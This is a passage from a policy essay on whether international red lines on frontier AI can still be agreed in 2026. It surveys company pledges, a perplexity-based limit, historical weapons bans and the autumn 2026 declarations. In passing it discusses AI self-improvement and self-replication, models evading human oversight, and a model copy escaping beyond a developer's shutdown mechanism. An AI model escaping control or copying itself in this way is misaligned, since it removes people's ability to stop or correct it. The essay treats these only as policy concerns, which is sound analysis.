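Self-improvement "with little or no human direction" had therefore not arrived at OpenAI by September, and a ban on it would still have been preventive. But all the mechanisms that make bans harder were already operating. The company had reorganised its research around agents, as an army reorganises around a weapon, and was competing with other companies doing the same. Any limit would have to specify how much of the existing automation could continue, and that amount will grow each month.

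### How the companies' own limits moved

Before any treaty exists, companies' promises are some of the best evidence on whether restraint gets harder with time. Anthropic's changes to its own promises are mixed evidence. In 2023 it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it was leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

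This is what the closing-window argument predicts. The company made its promise when the limit was far off and withdrew the promise when keeping it might have required a sacrifice.

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic will also wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

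OpenAI has mostly asked for common rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June 2026 it called for an international body that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic. OpenAI has also pledged to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who think they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to do it.

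#### A limit based on prediction

The most specific proposal came on 22 November from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning would be a sufficient milestone.

Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability *p* to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next, and the log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a long text. A lower score means better predictions. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If the logarithm is the natural one, the typical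 probability that a model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) has risen from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, where that probability would be about 50%.

The score is attractive for a red line on self-improvement because it applies no matter how much of the research AI did. Drafters could limit the result without regulating the process, so they would not have to define "little or no human direction".

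One problem, which Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes each one easier to predict, so its models would look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Scoring every model per word or per character on the same text would remove most of that difference. A harder problem is that developers also make models more capable through later training and better tools, which don't necessarily lower the score. Pachocki allows for "other measurements" but doesn't specify them.

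He also doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He doesn't know which abilities the next stage will bring, and he warns that "we may not be testing for them today". He has better information than almost any government, yet he faces the difficulty Collingridge described.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh but has some basis, since an evolving limit with no number does not yet restrain anyone. The proposal does outline a regulated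 tier, in which companies may continue if they meet conditions.

Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, supports the companies' call but doubts they can carry it out. He argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. He wants the companies to agree on limits first and then take them to governments, including China's.

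The record of 2026 therefore only partly fits the argument that the window for a ban is closing. The companies have a larger stake than ever, and the two leading ones asked for limits more urgently in November than they had in January. They want limits that bind everyone, which would put them at little disadvantage to their rivals. Governments are moving less quickly, and Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Companies may become more willing to accept a ban while armed forces and intelligence agencies become less willing.

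### Bans that came late

Chemical weapons and landmines are counterexamples, because states banned both after using them on a large scale. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million more. In 1925 governments agreed to ban its use, though many reserved the right to reply in kind and none had to give up its stocks. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. States agreed a full ban in 1993, 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres. By 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

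A weapon can still be banned after armies adopt it. Armies gave up chemical weapons even though they had budgets, doctrine and factories for them. The late bans also avoided the mistakes of 1899, because by 1993 negotiators knew what the weapons were and how armies delivered them.

Both late bans had advantages that AI red lines may lack. By the end of the Cold War, the main holders of chemical weapons had little military use for them and had nuclear and precise conventional weapons instead. A 1996 study for the ICRC argued that landmines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of wars, and the states that thought otherwise stayed out of the mine treaty. Recursive self-improvement, by contrast, would become more valuable as it worked better, so it is hard to picture a government giving it up because it had proved to be of little use.

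Gas and mines also did visible harm that the world as a whole could survive. They killed people in particular places and left survivors who could testify, so states could take decades to respond. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could stop might not leave a chance to respond afterward. Some AI red lines could still be set after the harm appears. Manipulative chatbots and mass surveillance do harm that people can see and that later laws can reduce, so a delay would be damaging but not fatal.

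Members could also destroy their stocks of nerve agent under inspection, as they did with mines, but a ban on an AI model comes too late once people have downloaded copies.

### Whether only a crisis will make agreement possible

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give a different account of timing in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by Chatham House, a research institute in London. They argue that binding agreement is close to impossible under present conditions and may become feasible only after an AI crisis. On this view, there was never much of an early window. In their account, the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Other countries mostly want access to the technology, and regulators have far less money and expertise than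 AI companies.

A crisis could change this because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes inaction more damaging. The paper's examples include a freeze in financial markets, the misuse of autonomous weapons and a failure that reveals how little control people have. It also cites the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to agreements on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. It treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

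How well governments responded depended on whether leaders presented the event as a shared threat, whether someone had legitimate authority to act, whether institutions already existed, and whether the main players' interests were close enough to keep the reforms going. After Chernobyl, for example, governments could negotiate at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed.

The cases are better evidence that crises can break a deadlock than that they produce bans. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty that required them to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, but they did not ban the type of reactor that had exploded. After the 2008 financial crisis, they made banks hold more capital and submit to closer supervision. In both cases, governments already depended on the industry and chose to make it safer. If an AI crisis comes when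 hospitals, banks and armies rely on the same few models, governments will probably do the same, and some may rescue the companies responsible. The crisis argument thus doesn't refute the closing-window argument, because how much any resulting agreement prohibits will still depend on how far adoption has gone.

The incidents of 2026 are a small test of whether a crisis can lead to limits on AI. They seem to have made the companies more willing to accept limits, although nobody died. They did not change the positions of the powers that matter in Geneva, but the agenda there was about weapons anyway. A crisis large enough to change a government's mind might be much worse, and relying on one is dangerous if the harm could be irreversible. Wilkinson and colleagues say they don't consider crises desirable.

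They also warn that the opportunity after a crisis is short, because attention moves on and established interests regain influence, so they mostly recommend preparing in advance. They say governments should draft treaty texts that include agreed red lines and give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. Engineers should develop ways to shut models down quickly, and officials in rival countries should have direct lines to each other. Someone who believed the window was closing would also do most of this now. The main difference is how much effort to spend on getting signatures before a crisis.

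By December, Krasodomski, who co-wrote the March paper, was recommending immediate diplomacy. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to lead on guardrails against loss of control. He adds that this needs the support of the United States and China, whose rivalry the March paper blamed for the deadlock.

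## Deadlines and partial agreements

Campaigners who think time is short tend to set a deadline. Both campaigns chose the end of 2026, and neither will get what it asked for by then. The deadline helped the weapons campaign more, because states were already due to hold a conference on autonomous weapons that year. Governments had no scheduled meeting at which they had to respond to the AI campaign.

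### Two deadlines for the same year

In a July 2023 policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. That October, he repeated the deadline with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC.

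The Secretary-General could not enforce his 2026 deadline for a treaty. He has no power to start treaty negotiations, and under the CCW he calls a conference only after the parties have asked for one. But his date matched one that governments had set for themselves. The parties were due to hold their Review Conference in 2026, and in November 2023 they gave their experts until then to finish a set of elements, though not a treaty.

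The AI campaign's deadline had less political backing. The politicians among its best-known signatories, such as the former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, had left office. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines also based the date on the technology rather than the diplomatic calendar. They cite a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which forecasters thought AI might be able to spread across the internet on its own as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. If the forecast is right, this is a sensible way to choose a date, but it gives governments no particular occasion to decide.

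| | Autonomous weapons | AI red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the date | The UN Secretary-General, then also the ICRC's president | Campaign organisations, with prominent supporters |
| Time allowed | About three and a half years | 15 months |
| Goal for the end of 2026 | A binding treaty | An international agreement, in operation and enforced |
| Body due to decide | The CCW's Review Conference | None |
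| What governments had agreed by early December | Talks until 2028 on an instrument that need not be binding | Declarations that prohibit nothing |

### What a deadline can do, and how it fails

A deadline works best when one side has given something in exchange for it. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to make it permanent, which the nuclear powers badly wanted. As part of the same package, they set a deadline of "no later than 1996" for a treaty banning nuclear tests. In August 1996 India blocked the finished text in a Geneva conference that works by consensus, so the text's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The negotiators met their deadline, although the test ban treaty's ratification clause has since kept it from taking effect.

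A deadline can also show which states oppose a treaty. Before November 2026, Russia and the United States could point out that the experts in Geneva were still working. At the Review Conference, the United States had to put its preference for a non-binding text in writing, and Russia had to reject the word "negotiate". Governments that want a treaty now know which states they would have to proceed without.

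The Global Call's deadline revealed hardly any opponents, because a government could let it pass without refusing anything. The clearest refusal came separately, at the General Assembly in September, when President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute.

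A deadline mostly puts pressure on the people who care about meeting it. In Geneva, supporters of a treaty made nearly all the concessions, while Russia could wait. Something similar happened in the climate talks. In 2007, governments gave themselves until the end of 2009 to reach a new agreement. At Copenhagen in December 2009, about two dozen leaders wrote a short accord at the last minute, and the full conference only "took note" of it.

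Missing a deadline also damages credibility. The Global Call's organisers wrote that 2026 "must be the year the world acts". If the year passes without action, they will have to explain why a later date is acceptable. Guterres will have left office by then, as his term ends on 31 December 2026, the same day as his deadline.

Missing a deadline doesn't always do permanent damage. Two years after Copenhagen, governments set a new date of 2015 and met it with the Paris Agreement. But nearly every state met at a climate conference each year, so negotiators could return to the subject automatically. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention were supposed to finish before a review conference in late 2001, but the United States rejected the draft that July, and the convention still has no inspectors. AI red lines have no regular conference, so a missed date could easily hurt them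 more than it hurt the climate talks.

### The ozone treaty as a fast case

The Global Call's organisers cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that governments can agree on serious limits. It is one of the fastest important treaties, though how fast depends on the starting date used.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warn that CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone |
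| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which provides for research and cooperation but sets no limits. They also ask the UN's environment programme to prepare a protocol on CFCs, for 1987 if possible |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on the protocol open in Geneva |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, which requires members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
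| January 1989 | The protocol takes effect |
| June 1990 | Members agree to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Members bring the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries |

The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning, 28 months after news of the ozone hole, and about nine months after formal talks opened. Governments made their first joint declaration about the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. More time has already passed since then than the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

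Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The first limits were modest, but the protocol made them easy to tighten. If members cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Originally, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' use of the chemicals.

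This rule would be worth copying for AI, because any threshold will quickly become outdated. Drafters could weight votes by computing power so that the United States and China had a large say but neither had a veto. However, neither country is likely to let others change its limits by vote.

AI red lines share some of the conditions that allowed governments to agree on the ozone treaty quickly. There are few producers, and some of them want common rules, as DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, did from 1986. Governments can also cite the incidents of 2026, though these are less clear evidence than the ozone hole was. The main difference is that the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, pushed for cuts, whereas its president now rejects international rules on AI. The ozone case is good evidence that a treaty can come quickly when the leading producer's government wants one, but it offers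 little guidance for cases where that government does not.

### The eleven principles of 2019

The weapons talks produced their first partial agreement in 2019, long before the deadline. Experts had agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, a year later. The CCW's parties then adopted all eleven.

Several of the principles restate existing law, namely that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must review new weapons. Others are cautions, for example to consider the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, or not to treat machines as human. One protects peaceful technology from being held back. None of them bans a weapon. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, which a government can quote against anyone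 who wants to negotiate elsewhere.

The texts that followed the principles added little to them, though the experts' report of September 2026 still repeated some. The parties never used the principles as the starting point for a negotiation.

Article 36 was right that the principles let France and Germany claim a success, but the principles probably didn't prevent the treaty the campaign wanted. Russia and the United States opposed a treaty before the principles existed, and France and Germany later moved towards negotiations. A better criticism is that the principles made years of slow talks look like progress.

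### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments made two general statements on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, and Britain proposed another agreement for 2027, but none of the three contains a prohibition.

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Proposed for 2027 |
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Six countries at first, nine on a list published the next day | The G20, if its members agree |
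| United States and China | Absent | Absent | Both are members of the G20 |
| Companies | None signed | Nine or ten signed, without Google or Meta | Britain has asked them to be open and accept evaluation |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Signatories will share information, and explore a cooperation mechanism | Developers should report them quickly |
| Prohibitions | None | None | None proposed |

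Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the Call for Control. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it (Office of the President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By the next day, leaders from 21 countries had signed, but none from the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

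*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

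The request for "mandatory" testing is weaker than it sounds because the leaders address it to companies, which can require testing of their own staff but can also drop the requirement. Only a government can make testing a legal duty, and the signatories did not promise to do so. Testing before deployment also does not cover models that companies use only internally.

The third request comes closest to a red line because it assumes that thresholds exist. But crossing a threshold under the Call would lead to a meeting, whereas crossing a red line is a breach. The meeting would still be useful, since governments learned of some 2026 incidents months late. The request would also require someone to define the thresholds, and an institution that had done so could later prohibit crossing them.

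Aguirre welcomed the leaders' appeals but wanted more practical steps, such as licensing, liability for companies, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He asked every country to act immediately, so these steps do not depend on a treaty.

### The Paris declaration

France was absent from the Call, but its president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the next meeting. About fifty people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part on 9 November, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but the United States did not sign.

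The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research or campaign groups as the first signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but did not list Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies.

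Five of those nine had also signed the Call for Control, so fifteen of the Call's original countries, including Germany, had not joined the Paris list. The two texts overlap heavily, so it isn't clear why a government would sign only one. Signatories of Macron's text commit to more, which may explain part of the gap. Macron also included companies, whose signatures may matter more than those of countries with no frontier developer.

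Even the published versions differ slightly. On the Canadian prime minister's site, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". That addition is valuable to a campaign for enforceable limits, though the signatories do not provide for an inspector.

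Their commitments fall under three headings:

- **Evaluation.** Policy makers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for assessing frontier models. They will publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format.
- **Responsibility.** Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose known risks and be able to shut down their models.
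- **Warning.** Signatories will share information on serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown commitment is the strongest of the commitments. Developers promise mechanisms to stop "model operations within their control, including during training and internal use". Including internal use closes a gap in the Call for Control. But the words "within their control" exclude the cases that the Global Call's example of a shutdown red line was meant to prevent. If a copy of a model escaped to someone else's computers, or someone downloaded the model, the developer could keep its promise while that copy went on running.

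Other commitments have similar limits. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms can keep those terms. The promise to comply with national standards is firm, but it requires nothing in countries that have set none. Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

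The campaign's allies disagreed about the declaration. AI Safety Connect, which had joined the September demand for limits on recursive self-improvement, signed it. CeSIA, the French group that helps run the Global Call, was not on the list of signatories and said the text lacked teeth, Stanciuc reports. Both positions are reasonable, because the declaration gives campaigners promises they can hold companies to but sets no common limit on risk.

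### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is pursuing its plan through the G20, which includes both the United States and China, an advantage the other two texts lack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the idea of a global agreement in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and gave it four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

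According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and described recursive self-improvement as a dangerous tipping point. Yet none of the four guardrails would forbid or limit it. The principle behind them, that people must always keep control of AI, is very close to a sentence in the Call for Control.

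The Compact's details could still change, because Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. If those standards included a threshold for automated research, the Compact would go further than anything governments have signed.

The G20 will make a partial agreement harder, because its leaders normally issue declarations that every member accepts. Britain therefore faces the same problem as the chair in Geneva. In November 2025 most members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott of the summit, which suggests that consensus isn't absolute. But a Compact without the United States would lose its advantage over the other texts. Krasodomski is probably right that Britain needs both the United States and China.

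Britain has also put the Compact ahead of its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards abroad before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Britain could pass binding rules for companies on its territory without anyone else's consent. If the Compact is weak or late, waiting for it will have delayed those rules.

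### The campaign's own targets

The Global Call's organisers had planned a process in which governments could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. The year was to end with either a General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines or a ministerial statement launching treaty talks.

Neither had happened by early December. The organisers' account of their first months lists workshops, contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and support from politicians, but no red lines that governments had adopted, so a resolution would have had nothing to welcome.

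Serving leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries on several continents signed the Call for Control. This ministerial statement would have met the target if they had agreed to launch negotiations on prohibitions, but they agreed instead to explore an institution. The consensus rule cannot explain this, because nobody outside the group could veto the text. These governments either did not want to negotiate a treaty yet or did not want to start without the main AI powers.

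The missing resolution has a similar explanation. A resolution was the easier target, since no single state could have blocked it, but it needed a government sponsor and a short text that other governments could support. The weapons campaign has had such sponsors every year since 2023. Finding one may be the AI campaign's most useful task for 2027.

### Whether partial agreements lead to binding ones

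Campaigners often defend a weak agreement as a first step, and sometimes they are right. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, after the United States and the Soviet Union had each said they had no intention of doing so. The resolution was not legally binding, but in January 1967 the same rule became part of the Outer Space Treaty, which both countries signed.

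Nuclear accident reporting is another example. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on which accidents countries should report to each other. Few governments paid them much attention until the Chernobyl disaster the following April. Negotiators then used the guidelines as a starting point for a binding treaty on reporting.

The UN effort to ban human cloning, by contrast, never produced a treaty, although the Global Call's organisers count it as a success. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings to produce babies, a practice nearly every government opposed. The United States and others wanted the treaty to ban the cloning of embryos for research as well. Governments could not agree, so in March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. AI negotiators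 could repeat this mistake if they kept self-replication and self-improvement in one red line, as the campaign's example does.

Negotiations over forests followed the same pattern more slowly. Governments that wanted a forest treaty at the 1992 Rio summit got a non-binding statement of principles instead. In 2007, governments adopted another non-binding text.

Military AI may be following the same course. About sixty governments, including those of the United States and China, supported the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) on responsible military use of AI. By the 2026 summit in Spain, neither the United States nor China would endorse the plan.

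On civilian AI, the United States and China both accepted at Bletchley Park that serious risks could come from misuse of frontier AI or from problems of control, as the UK government announced at the time. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, went further in Seoul. They recognised that AI could pose "severe risks" if it gave meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and that AI that evades human oversight or copies itself without permission could also do so, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

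That summit, held in February 2025, ended with a general appeal for transparent and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China but not the United States or Britain, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The Seoul statement named two of the campaign's red-line subjects more than a year before the Global Call, but governments never turned it into limits. In some respects, the Seoul statement was closer to a red line than the Paris declaration of 2026.

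In the successful cases, the early text contained something that could become binding. The 1963 resolution contained the prohibition itself, and the only two countries able to break it had accepted it. The accident guidelines listed what to report. The Vienna Convention on ozone set no limits, but the conference that adopted it also ordered work on a protocol and named a target year for it. Texts that contained only general principles, like those on forests, mostly led to more statements of principle.

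By this measure, the autumn statements on AI will probably not lead to a prohibition. They contain no ban, no date for one, and no instruction to draft one. Their provisions on reporting incidents are more likely to become binding. They resemble the 1985 guidelines, the companies that would have to report have already agreed to share information, and a serious accident could make governments want binding rules quickly. Signatories could prepare now by agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident. The Paris declaration only recognises that such an agreement would be valuable.

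It is harder to show that partial agreements prevent binding ones. When a treaty failed and states settled for a declaration, those states might have refused the treaty anyway, as Russia and the United States probably would have refused one on autonomous weapons in 2019. The strongest evidence that a partial agreement took the place of a binding one is a government that had a binding option and put it off, as Britain has done with its AI law.

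Britain could make the Compact more than another declaration by adding a draft rule against unauthorised self-replication and a date for deciding on it. Governments would then have to accept the rule or refuse it in public, which the Global Call's deadline did not require.
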